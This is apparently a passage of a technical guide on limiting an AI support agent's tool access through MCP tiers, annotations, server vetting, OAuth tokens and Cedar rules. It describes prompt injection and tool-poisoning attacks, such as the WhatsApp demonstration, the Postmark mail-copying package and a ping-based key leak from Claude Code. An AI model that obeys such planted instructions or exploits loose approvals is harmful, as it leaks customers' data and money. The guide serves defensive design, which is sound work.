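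The UT Austin lecture sorts actions by their effect. An agent can observe automatically, using a narrow credential. It can also make reversible changes to its own workspace automatically, but reversible changes to shared material require a notice. Consequential actions that reach the outside world need a person to approve the exact action. Irreversible or destructive actions need approval from two people, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards.

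None of these schemes was written for a retailer, so the table applies their criteria and examples to its actions.

| Action | AWS | Stanford University | UT Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one customer's record | Runs autonomously | No approval | Automatic |
| Correct a delivery note in a record | Runs autonomously or with notice | Approval | Notice |
| Refund $40 | Notice, or approval if the retailer considers refunds irreversible | Approval | Approval of the exact refund |
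| Send a reply | Approval | Approval | Approval of the exact message |
| Delete a record that the retailer can restore for 30 days | Notice, or approval if the impact is high | Approval | Two people, because deleting data is an example of the strictest class |

All three require approval for sending a reply, but they treat the restorable deletion quite differently. The essay on tianpan.co, which differs even more from UT Austin, would let the agent delete the record immediately and let the user undo the deletion within the 30 days. Whether that is reasonable depends on someone noticing the mistake in time, and a customer who writes in once a year might not.

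Stanford's list is the easiest to apply consistently, since employees will rarely disagree about whether a refund is spending. However, it requires the same approval for a $2 refund as for a $2,000 one. AWS warns that treating every action alike either slows routine work or lets serious actions through, but its classes rely on each customer's judgement of impact. These schemes are advice, and their publishers don't report how many bad actions each one prevents. Like AWS's classes, the retailer's scale allows small, recoverable mistakes, but it also sets fixed amounts so that employees don't have to judge each case.

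### Tiers for the support agent

Applied to the eleven actions, the retailer's illustrative scale gives the following tiers.

| Action | Tier | What decides the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail | 0 | Returns only senders, dates and subject lines, 20 at a time |
| Read mail | 1 | Returns one customer's correspondence |
| Draft mail | 0 | Only employees see the draft |
| Send mail | 2 to the address on the customer's record; 3 to any other | The retailer cannot recall a message |
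| Read record | 1 | Returns one customer's details |
| Update record | 1 for delivery notes; 2 for contact details | New contact details change where later messages go |
| Export records | 3 | Covers every customer |
| Delete record | 3 | Nobody can restore the record |
| Look up payments | 1 | Returns one customer's payments |
| Refund | 1 up to $50; 2 above $50 and up to $500; 3 above $500 | The amount |
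| Fetch page | 1 for listed sites; 3 for any other | The address can carry data to whoever runs the site |

An employee must approve changes to a customer's contact details, even though those changes can be reversed, because the firewall checks outgoing mail against the address on the customer's record. If the agent could change that address freely, an attacker could get it to enter a new one and send a message there, and the message would pass the recipient check. The agent can edit delivery notes within limits without approval.

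The refund's tier depends on the amount in the call. If all refunds shared one tier, either a $5 refund would go to an employee or the agent could issue a $5,000 refund alone. The payments server takes amounts in cents, so an `amount_cents` of 5000 ($50) falls in tier 1, 5001 in tier 2 and 50001 in tier 3. An employee can still issue a tier 3 refund directly in the payment system.

The $50 threshold balances losses from wrong refunds against employees' time. Suppose the agent issues 300 refunds a month between $20 and $50, averaging $35, and 1% of them are wrong. The retailer loses $105 a month. If an employee earns $30 an hour and needs two minutes to review each refund, reviewing all 300 costs $300, which is more than it could save even if the employee caught every mistake.

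That calculation assumes errors are occasional, but an attacker can make them much more common. Two hundred fraudulent refunds of $50 would cost $10,000 without an employee reviewing any of them. The retailer also has to limit the total the agent can refund in a day, and it should apply the thresholds to the total refunded on each order. A second $40 refund on an order would then bring the total to $80 and require approval.

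#### Why most reads are not in tier 0

Searching mail is the only retrieval action that runs freely. Reading a customer's letter or record changes nothing, but it puts private data into the model's context, and a later call can send that data elsewhere, as happened in GitLost.

Size matters for reads as well. Exporting the customer table doesn't change the database, but the retailer puts it in tier 3 based on its other questions. A scheme based only on what an action changes would put the export in the same tier as reading one record.

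Some read actions also bring in text written by strangers, and even an email's subject line can contain planted instructions. A tier describes one action, so it can't show how a read changes the risk of later actions. As the essay on tianpan.co points out, a plan can be riskier than its riskiest tool.

The retailer should therefore also record, beside each action, whether it returns private data and whether it returns text that outsiders wrote. The firewall can use the second fact to recognise a tainted session, one in which the agent has read content from a source the retailer does not trust. Searching mail, reading mail and fetching pages all return outsiders' text. Reading a record may too, if customers can type their own delivery notes.

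### MCP's tool annotations

A tool server can supply some of this information. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let servers attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. Apart from a display title, there are four annotations, each true or false. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers explained what a client, the part of the host that connects to a tool server, could do with each.

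| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, not just add to them | True | Show a warning first if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
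| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may modify and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. This is the same principle as putting unclassified actions in tier 3.

Accurate annotations would help with some of the retailer's actions. If the payments server refuses a second refund of the same charge, its refund action can carry `idempotentHint: true`, and the host can safely retry after a timeout. But the annotations don't cover how sensitive the data is or how much a call returns. The export action could truthfully carry `readOnlyHint: true`, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then let the agent copy the entire customer table.

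Many servers also supply no annotations at all. In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had none. Of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and the other 122 annotated none. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so an organisation that judges by well-known servers will overestimate how often it can use annotations. Afsar sampled only servers that run on the user's own machine and come from one package registry, npm, so remote servers may differ.

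Few hosts act on the annotations that do exist. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits do by default when an agent calls an MCP tool. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI used annotations to decide whether to ask the user about potentially destructive calls. For 39 of the others, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to the path the researchers examined. The remaining host, Qwen Code, left the decision to a language model.

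### Whether to trust a server's own description

Whoever writes a tool server also writes its annotations, and could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem during the original review. He thought annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but asked what a client could do with one it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

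As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but lets each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference for its C# software kit, is stricter and tells clients never to base tool-use decisions on hints from untrusted servers.

The maintainers answer the objection by separating hints from guarantees. If a proposal only works when an annotation is true, they regard it as a contract that the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime should enforce. An organisation that must prevent a tool from leaking data needs network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software). A hint can still help a policy engine that compares it with other evidence, or help a user understand what a tool does.

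This answer seems right, but it leaves open how a firewall should treat a hint from an unfamiliar server. One sensible rule is to let such a hint raise an action's tier but never lower it. Falsely labeling a tool destructive only causes an unnecessary approval, but falsely labeling it read-only could let the agent delete records unchecked. For servers that the retailer writes and runs itself, hints can also lower a tier, provided somebody reviews them along with the code.

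To estimate the effect of relying on hints, Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools from the registry with 25 popular applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing required a person to approve the call. That figure would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user unless the server had labelled a tool read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their own servers had labelled as safe.

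Some of those labels may be mistakes rather than lies, and others may be defensible, because the language models that classified tools for the study counted a few reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. The 5.4% covers only destructive tools that the study's automated search flagged. Including the tools the search missed raises the figure for all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%.

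Asking the user about every tool that lacks a reassuring label would also produce many unnecessary questions. Among tools that the search flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. A retailer that classifies its own eleven actions can avoid most of those questions, because it can put a harmless action in tier 0 without waiting for the server's author to label it.

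### Proposed annotations

A change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) begins as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which becomes a draft when it has a sponsor. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four draft additions under discussion, including SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984. The interest group that discusses them can only make recommendations.

SEP-1862 would let a client send a tool's intended arguments to the server before the call and receive hints specific to that call. For the retailer, the hints could differ between changing a delivery note and changing an email address. SEP-1913, which GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after finding gaps while running MCP in production, would add annotations to the data a tool returns, marking it as private, sensitive or possibly malicious. Those marks would stay with the data through the session, so a host could stop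 private data from reaching a tool that communicates with outsiders. SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces.

Three other proposals, for hints about secrets, unsafe output and trust, had no sponsor in March 2026. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, a proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant and its pull request closes, but its author can revive it by finding a sponsor.

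The protocol had gained no new tool annotations by its July revision. None of the 36 accepted or final proposals in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, an index from the spring, adds one, and the protocol's list of changes for July includes none. An organisation that needs these distinctions now has to record them in its own policy. Even if the drafts are accepted, each server will still describe its own tools, so organisations will still have to decide whether to trust those descriptions.

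### Wrong and outdated tiers

Classifying actions takes some judgement. Yao and colleagues used two language models to label tools, and even with access to the source code, the models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in only 89% of cases. The retailer can have two employees score each action separately and, if they disagree, use the stricter tier until they resolve the disagreement.

Tools that mix reading and writing are especially easy to misclassify. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) describes a `manage_files` tool that reads or deletes files depending on one of its arguments. MCP's hints apply to the whole tool, so the server has to label it destructive, and the user then has to confirm harmless reads. If an operator instead classifies the tool by its most common use, deletions run with as few checks as reads.

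The best remedy is to split such a tool into separate actions. If someone else runs the server, the firewall can assign tiers by argument, as it does for refunds. A call with `"action": "read"` might go in tier 1 and one with `"action": "delete"` in tier 3. Any value the policy doesn't list should also go in tier 3, because the server may later accept new ones, such as `"archive"` or `"share"`.

When a tier is too strict, employees approve nearly every held call, and most of those calls turn out to be reads. The firewall's records may look normal when a tier is too lenient, because the firewall allowed each call as a read. The retailer has to compare those records with the change history of the service behind the tool. If a customer's record changed at the moment of a supposedly read-only call, the tier is too lenient.

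A correct tier can also become outdated when the tool changes. Bharti, cited by Afsar, followed 19,099 servers in the MCP registry for 89 days. Only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Reviewing the most active servers more often would therefore catch many changes, but not all the important ones. A server's owner can change what a tool does without editing its description, and a server that rarely changes can still have one important change.

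The firewall can catch visible changes to a tool by storing its name, description, arguments and hints with its tier. If the server later supplies anything different, the action moves to tier 3 until somebody reviews it. However, under the July revision of MCP, tool lists specify how long clients may reuse a stored copy. During that time, the firewall may be checking an old list and miss a change the server has already made.

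A tool's tier can become wrong because of changes elsewhere, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the retailer had put deletion in tier 2 because its database kept deleted records for 30 days, and an administrator then turned that feature off to save storage. The delete action would keep the same name, arguments and hints, but an employee's mistaken approval would now destroy the record permanently. Stanford University requires owners to update a system's classification as its capabilities change, but here the agent's capabilities haven't changed. The retailer would have to record the 30-day recovery period as the reason for the tier and regularly test that deleted records can still be recovered during that period.

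## Admitting connectors and limiting their credentials

The retailer's tiers depend on each tool working as described. Whoever runs the tool server can misdescribe a tool from the start or change an accurately described one later. The retailer therefore has to decide which servers to connect and limit the credential behind each one, so that a bad server or a misled agent can do less damage.

### Checking a tool server before connecting it

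Before admitting a server, an organisation should establish who publishes it, what code it runs and whether its tools can change after approval. How much the organisation can find out depends on where the server runs. A local server is a package that the organisation downloads and runs on its own machines, so its staff can read the code and stay on one version. A remote server runs on the publisher's machines, so its users see only the tool list and the results, and the publisher can replace the code at any time.

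Suppose the retailer wrote its own servers for customer records and payments, uses a remote server run by its mail provider, and took the web server from a public package registry. The mail provider already stores the retailer's mail, so connecting its server exposes little new information to the provider. The web server deserves the most suspicion, even though it only fetches pages, because a stranger wrote it and its tool description goes into the same model context as customers' letters.

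The NSA recommends giving MCP servers the strictest code review an organisation has and choosing servers that are still actively maintained, since many popular ones are not. It prefers servers that the organisation runs locally for private data. It also advises keeping an inventory of connected servers and scanning the network for any that employees installed without approval, since these may have skipped the review.

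### Tool poisoning and name collisions

A server can influence an agent before the agent calls any of its tools, because the model reads the tools' descriptions first. In tool poisoning, a publisher hides instructions to the model in a description. For example, the web server's description could tell the model to fetch a certain address before answering any customer, and to include the customer's name in that address.

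The NSA's guidance describes a tool poisoning demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a client was connected to a trusted third-party server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, so a user who read it before approving the server would have found nothing wrong. After its second use, the server switched to a description that manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or asking for approval.

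Reviewing the WhatsApp server would not have helped either, since the attack did not depend on any fault in it. When the retailer reviews a new server, it should therefore check what that server could make the agent do with the servers already connected. A web server that would be harmless by itself is a greater risk when the agent also has access to the mail and customer records.

Two servers can also offer tools with the same name. If the mail server and a newly connected server both have a tool called `send`, a host that looks up tools by name alone could pass a customer's reply to the wrong server. The NSA reports that some MCP software finds tools automatically in public registries or local modules, and that attackers have used matching names to get their own code loaded. Clients often have no way to specify which server's tool to call.

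A gateway can identify each tool by its server and name together, such as `mail-provider/send`, and refuse tools from any server that isn't on an approved list. This determines which server receives a call once the model has written it. The model can still pick the wrong tool if two approved servers offer tools with similar descriptions, so the retailer should also leave duplicates off the agent's tool list.

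### Silent changes and the Postmark server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025, the company Koi Security reported that `postmark-mcp`, a package that let agents send mail through Postmark, had started secretly copying every message to an outsider. Postmark had not published the package. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added the one line of code that sent the copies.

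The server added the extra recipient after accepting the call, so the tool's name, description and arguments could all stay the same. At a gateway between the agent and the server, the call would have looked like an ordinary reply to a customer. If the retailer had used this package, the firewall would have checked the recipient against the customer's record and passed every message.

The usual defence against such changes is pinning, which means recording exactly what somebody approved and refusing anything different. An organisation can pin a tool's definition, the package behind it, or both.

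The retailer's firewall already pins definitions if it stores each tool's details with its tier and moves changed tools to tier 3. It can detect changes by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any character does, and show a reviewer the old and new text side by side. It can also give the model the stored description instead of the live one, so a changed description never reaches the model.

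To pin a package, the organisation installs one exact version, checks the fingerprint of the downloaded files and turns off automatic updates. It then installs an update only after somebody has read and approved the changes, which also delays security fixes.

The WhatsApp and Postmark cases show why one kind of pin is not enough.

| Change | Pinning the definition | Pinning the package |
|---|---|---|
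| The same code shows a new description after its second use, as in the WhatsApp demonstration | Catches it | Misses it |
| An update copies outgoing mail to a stranger, as in the Postmark case | Misses it | Holds the update for review |
| The publisher of a remote server replaces the code behind an unchanged tool | Misses it | Impossible, because the publisher holds the code |
| The server was malicious when somebody approved it | Misses it | Misses it |

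Under MCP's July revision, a host can subscribe to notices that a server's tool list has changed (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). But the server itself sends those notices, so a malicious server can withhold them. The NSA found that a trusted server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without anyone's approval, and that users are often unaware of the change.

Re-approval need not take much time. At the average rate in the registry count that Afsar cites, a retailer with four servers would expect about one rewritten description every nine months.

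### Ox Security's counts of suspicious servers

How much pinning can achieve depends on how often servers turn malicious after approval rather than being malicious from the start. Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its report Plug and Pray. The company tracked suspicious components among MCP servers, npm and PyPI packages, and agent skills, which are bundles of instructions that extend what an agent can do.

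According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the flagged MCP servers contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code as soon as they were installed or loaded. For agent skills, those figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% of the skills contained instructions telling agents to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of these components because the harmful part is written in English.

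Ox found that 82% of the MCP servers were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with, and pinning would have preserved the malicious one. It also found that 67% ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where nobody else could verify the code. It could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. On these figures, review before connection matters more than pinning, and the Postmark package, which had clean early versions, was the less common kind of threat.

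These numbers come from a vendor that gains business when people worry about the problem, and they depend on how Ox decided what to flag. The 22% is also a share of servers Ox had already flagged, so it isn't the chance that a server picked from a registry is poisoned. The figures are better evidence of what kinds of attack exist than of how common they are.

### Whose credential the agent uses

Even a non-malicious server with stable tools will carry out a harmful call if the agent makes one, so the credential the server uses has to limit the damage. The retailer can give the agent the employee's token, a service account that all sessions share, or an identity of its own.

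| | Employee's own token | Shared service account | Separate agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Everything the employee may do | The same things in every session, whoever asked | Only what the employee, the agent and the task all permit |
| Whom the service's log shows | The employee | The account | The agent, and the employee it acted for |
| Main weakness | Much more access than most tasks need | Employees can do things through the agent that they can't do themselves | The retailer has to build and maintain more |

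Auth0, which sells identity software, warns in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) against giving an agent an employee's token, because people use their permissions selectively. An employee who is allowed to export the customer table does so perhaps twice a year, for a reason. An agent with the same token can export the table during any task, and lacks the employee's discretion.

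Silverlock points out that organisations designed service accounts for long-lived software such as payroll systems, and that these accounts often have broad scopes and keys that nobody replaces for years. When an agent uses a service account, the server also can't tell which user made the request. If a trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds asks the agent to issue one, the payments server checks only the account's permission and issues the refund. This is another case of the confused deputy problem.

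A separate identity lets software combine several limits. In Silverlock's design, each kind of task has a template listing what it may do. When a task starts, software takes the intersection of the template, the rights of the person who asked and the rights of the agent, then applies the policies of whoever owns the data. If T, P and A are those three sets of rights, the most the task can do is

C = T ∩ P ∩ A

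less anything the owner's policies exclude. Suppose the template for a double charge allows reading mail, looking up payments and refunding. The agent may do all of these, but the trainee may only read mail and look up payments. The intersection leaves out refunds, so the trainee's session can find the second charge but needs a colleague to refund it. For a question about a late parcel, the template lists no refund, and even the manager's session has none.

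### An OAuth grant for the payments server

Most services issue such credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use somebody's account without learning their password. The program receives an access token, a string it attaches to its requests. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `payments:read`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the grant in MCP as follows.

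1. The host sends the payments server a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply gives the address of a metadata file and should also list the scopes the request needs.
2. The metadata file points to an authorization server, the program that signs employees in and issues tokens. The host identifies itself there with a client ID, which the retailer can register in advance.
3. The host generates a random secret and keeps it. It opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser and sends along a fingerprint of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the payments server. The employee approves the request.
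4. The browser returns to the host with a temporary code. The host exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted the code could not redeem it without the secret.
5. The host attaches the token to every later request. The payments server must check that the token is valid and meant for this server, and it refuses a request that the token's scopes don't cover.

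Following these steps can still produce an overly broad token. If the payments server's first refusal lists no scopes, then under the specification the host should request every scope in the server's metadata. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a careless developer may have included them all. The retailer can prevent the token from being too broad by configuring its authorization server to refuse scopes outside the agent's job.

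An agent's permissions can also expand during a session. If the agent tries to issue a refund with a token that covers only lookups, the payments server returns an error listing the required scope. The host should then request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. This spares employees from approving the same permissions again, but a session that began with a question about a parcel can end with permission to issue refunds. A planted instruction can trigger the same process just by getting the agent to attempt a refund. An employee may still have to approve the larger grant, but she may do so out of habit because the approval page and the permission are familiar.

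Silverlock takes the opposite position, that a scope request should never add authority to a task already under way. Work that needs more rights should begin as a new task with a new authorisation. For the support agent this is the better rule, because the double charge and the late parcel are different jobs and the retailer loses little by starting a second session. It would suit a research agent less well, since nobody knows at the start which sources it will need. The MCP specification allows either choice. It recommends that hosts acting for a user try to obtain the larger grant, but lets agents acting on their own behalf give up immediately.

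#### Binding the token to one server

The address that the host sends in step 3 is the `resource` parameter, defined by the internet standard RFC 8707. It is meant to make the token usable only at that address. Without it, a dishonest web server that received a token from the host might present the same token to the payments server and start issuing refunds. If the token specifies the web server's address, the payments server should reject it.

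This protection depends on three programs. The host must send the parameter, even if the authorization server ignores it. The authorization server must write the address into the token, though Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that not all of them can. The receiving server must then check the address. The retailer can test this check in a minute by sending its payments server a valid token for the mail server and confirming that the request fails.

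#### Short expiry

A thief can use a stolen access token only until it expires. The MCP specification recommends short lifetimes for access tokens but doesn't specify a duration. Silverlock goes further and ties the token's lifetime to the task, so that it expires no later than the task ends.

The token for a refund might then contain these fields, with invented values:

```json
{"iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
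 "sub": "employee-17",
 "act": {"sub": "support-agent"},
 "aud": "https://payments.retailer.example",
 "scope": "payments:read refunds:create",
 "customer": "C-2093",
 "iat": 1791374400,
 "exp": 1791375000}
```

The fields identify the authorization server that issued the token, the employee, the agent acting for her, the server that may accept the token, and the scopes. They also give the token's issue and expiry times in seconds, which are 600 seconds apart. The retailer added the `customer` field. With it, the payments server can refuse to look up anyone else's payments and doesn't need to interpret the conversation.

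Short expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it doesn't stop a misled agent from misusing its own valid token within the ten minutes. So that the employee doesn't have to sign in every ten minutes, an authorization server can issue a long-lived refresh token, which the host exchanges for new access tokens. Anyone who steals the refresh token can do the same, so the retailer has to keep it somewhere safer than the agent's working memory.

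### Keeping the secret from the model

A broker is a program that holds the long-lived secrets and issues short-lived tokens, each for a single task. Suppose the model writes a call to refund payment P-1182. The runtime, the software that executes the agent's calls, checks the call against the policy. It then requests a token from the broker covering refunds for this customer, attaches the token to the request and discards it afterwards. The model receives the result without seeing the token. Auth0, which sells a broker called Token Vault, notes that the model then has no credentials to reveal in response to a planted message.

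The broker's token might still leak through a log or a faulty server, so Silverlock recommends binding it to a cryptographic key that the runtime keeps. Under the DPoP standard, the runtime uses this key to sign a small proof for every request, and a thief with only the token can't produce one. The proof covers the request's method and address but not its body. All calls to an MCP server usually use the same method and address, so the proof can't be used to tell a $5 refund from a $5,000 one, and a separate check has to cover the amount.

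Local servers fit this arrangement poorly. Under the MCP specification, when the host starts a server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly, the server should take its credentials from environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Auth0 lists keeping long-lived keys there as a common mistake, and an agent that can run scripts on that machine may be able to read them. The retailer can have a small launcher fetch a short-lived token from the broker and place only that in the server's environment, so a leaked token soon expires. The retailer should also run the server under an operating-system account that the agent's scripts cannot inspect.

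A broker protects the secret but does not reduce what the agent is authorized to do. A message that gets the model to refund the wrong payment will still work with a brokered token if the policy and the token's scope allow the refund.

### Passing tokens on and delegating work

The payments server must itself call a payment processor, and MCP requires it to obtain a separate token for this from the processor's own authorization server. MCP forbids forwarding the token that arrived with the agent's request, a practice called token passthrough. Passthrough works only if the processor accepts a token meant for another server, which removes the protection that binding provided. Anyone who obtained such a token could then call the processor directly, bypassing the payments server's check for duplicate refunds. The processor also couldn't distinguish the payments server from any other program holding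 the token.

A tool server that connects many users to an outside service often uses one fixed client ID with that service. A user who has approved that ID once may not see the approval page again, so an attacker who registers a program with the tool server could use the earlier approval to receive a code for the user's account. The specification requires such a server to ask for the user's consent separately for each newly registered program.

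Agents also hand work to other agents. The support agent might ask a refund agent to handle the double charge, and the refund agent then calls the payments server. At each handover the rights should stay the same or shrink:

R(employee) ⊇ R(support agent) ⊇ R(refund agent)

If the employee may refund up to $500 and the support agent up to $50, a refund agent working for the support agent may also refund at most $50. Suppose the retailer gave the refund agent a $500 limit of its own. A customer could then get a $400 refund by sending a message that makes the support agent request it from the refund agent, even though the support agent could not pay that amount itself. If any agent in the chain can add rights, requests can bypass the limits on the agents before it.

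OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) supports such handovers. The support agent presents its token and asks the authorization server for one with a narrower scope or a different target. The new token can record each agent in the chain, so an investigator can trace a refund to the employee who started it. But the standard leaves the decision to the authorization server's policy and doesn't guarantee that the new token carries fewer rights. The retailer has to configure the rule and test it by requesting a scope the first token lacks. Silverlock's design also applies the rule to renewal, so a new token can't restore a right the task has lost. He considers existing standards better suited to a single handover than to long chains or tasks that several people share.

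### How MCP's authorization rules developed

The launch version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no general framework for authorization. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June, the project separated the tool server from the authorization server. Parecki (2025), who took part in the discussions, explains that tool servers no longer have to issue tokens or sign users in. The June revision also required clients to include the `resource` parameter, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November 2025 revision let hosts request further scopes as they need them, instead of requesting everything at the start (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

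The July 2026 revision of the specification, its fifth release according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), requires hosts to store their client credentials separately for each authorization server and never to use them with another. It also deprecates dynamic registration, which lets any program register itself with an authorization server on the spot. Instead, a program identifies itself by the web address of its description, so the authorization server can identify the domain associated with it.

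The July change that has caused the most confusion concerns issuer validation. An agent's host deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the host to send that server a code that an honest server issued, then uses the code to enter the victim's account. To prevent this, the honest server includes its address with the code, in a field called `iss`. The host compares this address with the one it had recorded before it opened the browser, and must stop if they differ.

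This check is mandatory for hosts but only recommended for authorization servers, though press accounts disagree on whether it is mandatory yet. A host must compare the address whenever it arrives. If no address arrives, the host rejects the response only if the authorization server has advertised that it always sends one. An older authorization server that sends no address is therefore still compliant, and its users get no protection from this check.

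The project's announcements can be read as either requiring the issuer field or allowing it to be missing. The release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) states that clients must validate the issuer but doesn't mention that the field may be missing, whereas Agentic AI Foundation does. In May, the release candidate post from Model Context Protocol had said that a future version would expect hosts to reject responses without the field. The proposal behind the change, from Model Context Protocol, attributes the delay to the fact that not every authorization server sends the field yet. A later draft of the specification from Model Context Protocol still only recommends that servers send it. An organisation that runs its own authorization server can start sending the field now and advertise that it does, and compliant hosts will then reject any response that lacks it.

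These rules apply only if a developer uses them, because authorization in MCP remains optional. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the network security vendor Tigera, approves of the July changes but notes that they only improve how a client authenticates to a server. Agent identity, delegation, the authorization of individual requests and audit remain outside the specification. The retailer's `act` field and its rule that rights must shrink are therefore its own additions, and a third-party tool server may ignore both.

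#### The NSA's findings on access control and tokens

The NSA's guidance, a non-binding 17-page advisory document from May 2026, gives an outside view of what developers had done with the earlier rules. It draws on the November 2025 specification, published research and demonstrations by security companies. It refers to "many" implementations but gives no count.

On access control, it finds that the protocol leaves each developer to decide how to link a session to an identity. Clients and servers also have no standard way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, so neither can verify what the other's user may do. If a developer sets up a server without restrictions for weather reports, it may later handle sensitive data with the same open access.

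The NSA objects that MCP relies on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, but does not specify how to refresh or revoke them or prevent their reuse. An attacker who captures a token could replay a message or impersonate a legitimate client. The NSA suggests signing messages and adding expiry times and replay protection.

The July revision fixes part of this problem. It removed protocol-level sessions, so attackers no longer have a session ID to steal. Its security chapter also requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens at each use for programs that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop applications. But it still only recommends short lifetimes for access tokens, so the NSA's broader complaint remains valid. Two organisations can both comply with MCP while one issues ten-minute tokens for single customers and the other runs its servers without authentication.

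### When the narrowest scope is still too wide

The retailer can choose only among the scopes a service offers. In an example from Auth0, a support agent needs to issue small goodwill refunds, but the billing service's only scope for changes is `billing:write`. That scope also lets the agent issue refunds of any size, change customers' payment methods and cancel subscriptions. If a user asks for a full refund of a $10,000 order, the credential doesn't prevent it. The GitHub connector in the 2025 attack had a similar weakness. According to the NSA, users granted it blanket access to act for them.

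In the example, the retailer has this problem with mail. Its provider offers one scope for reading and another for sending. The table compares the four connectors, using invented scopes.

| Connector | What the agent's job needs | Narrowest credential available | What that credential still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | One customer's letters, and replies to the address on her record | Read the mailbox; send mail | Reading every customer's letters, and writing to anyone |
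| Customer records | One customer's details | A token for one customer, because the retailer wrote the server | Nothing further |
| Payments | One customer's payments, and refunds up to $500 | A token for one customer, with permission to refund | Refunds above $500 |
| Web | Pages on listed sites | None, because the pages are public | Any public site |

Without the sending scope, the agent could only write drafts, and employees would have to send every reply themselves. That may be acceptable for a small shop. The reading scope can't be left out, because the agent has to read a letter to answer it.

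The retailer can limit what the mailbox contains. If customer letters arrive at an address that receives nothing else, the reading scope no longer covers staff correspondence or supplier invoices. Moving closed cases to an archive that the token can't reach further reduces the mail it can read. Even with both steps, the token still gives access to every current customer's letters.

For that, the retailer can write a small mail server that sits between the agent and the provider. The server holds the provider's broad token, and the agent's host reaches it with a separate, narrow token like the one for payments. MCP requires this separation. The server returns only emails to or from the customer in the `customer` field. The broker fills in that field when an employee opens the case, so a planted message can't change it by persuading the model to ask about somebody else.

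The broad token still exists, and a flaw in the new server that holds it could expose the whole mailbox. But the server is a few hundred lines of ordinary code that the retailer can review and test, and no text in a customer's letter can make it run a different search.

Narrower scopes would solve only part of the problem, even if every provider offered them. Auth0 advises against putting limits such as $50 into scope names, because the number of scopes would soon become unmanageable. If each amount, recipient and customer had a separate scope, employees would end up approving long lists without reading them. Such limits belong in rules that check each call's arguments.

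## Writing and enforcing rules on tool calls

The retailer writes its limits on the amount and recipient of each refund into the connector firewall's policy.

### The parts of a rule

A rule specifies who is acting, which action they want to take and on what. It can also set conditions on the call's arguments and context, such as the time of day. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which one rule permits refunds only if the user is John and the amount is below $500.

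Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, so a policy engine without policies denies everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes. One matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. Suppose the retailer forbids refunds above $500, and somebody later permits the agent to use every action on the payments server. The prohibition still applies, even if the person who added the permission didn't know about it.

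Rules that name only the action are often too loose. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many shell commands but allowed `ping` with any argument. `ping` looks up another computer's address before contacting it. A planted instruction made the agent put secret keys into the name it looked up, and the lookup sent them to the attacker. A rule limiting `ping` to approved domains would have blocked that call.

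### Refunds of $45, $180 and $900

The retailer's tiers let refunds of up to $50 run, hold those of up to $500 for an employee and refuse anything larger. In slightly simplified Cedar, the policy looks like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"support-agent",
        action == Action::"refund",
        resource == Server::"payments")
when { context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
       context.input.amount_cents <= 5000 };

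permit (principal == Agent::"support-agent",
        action == Action::"refund",
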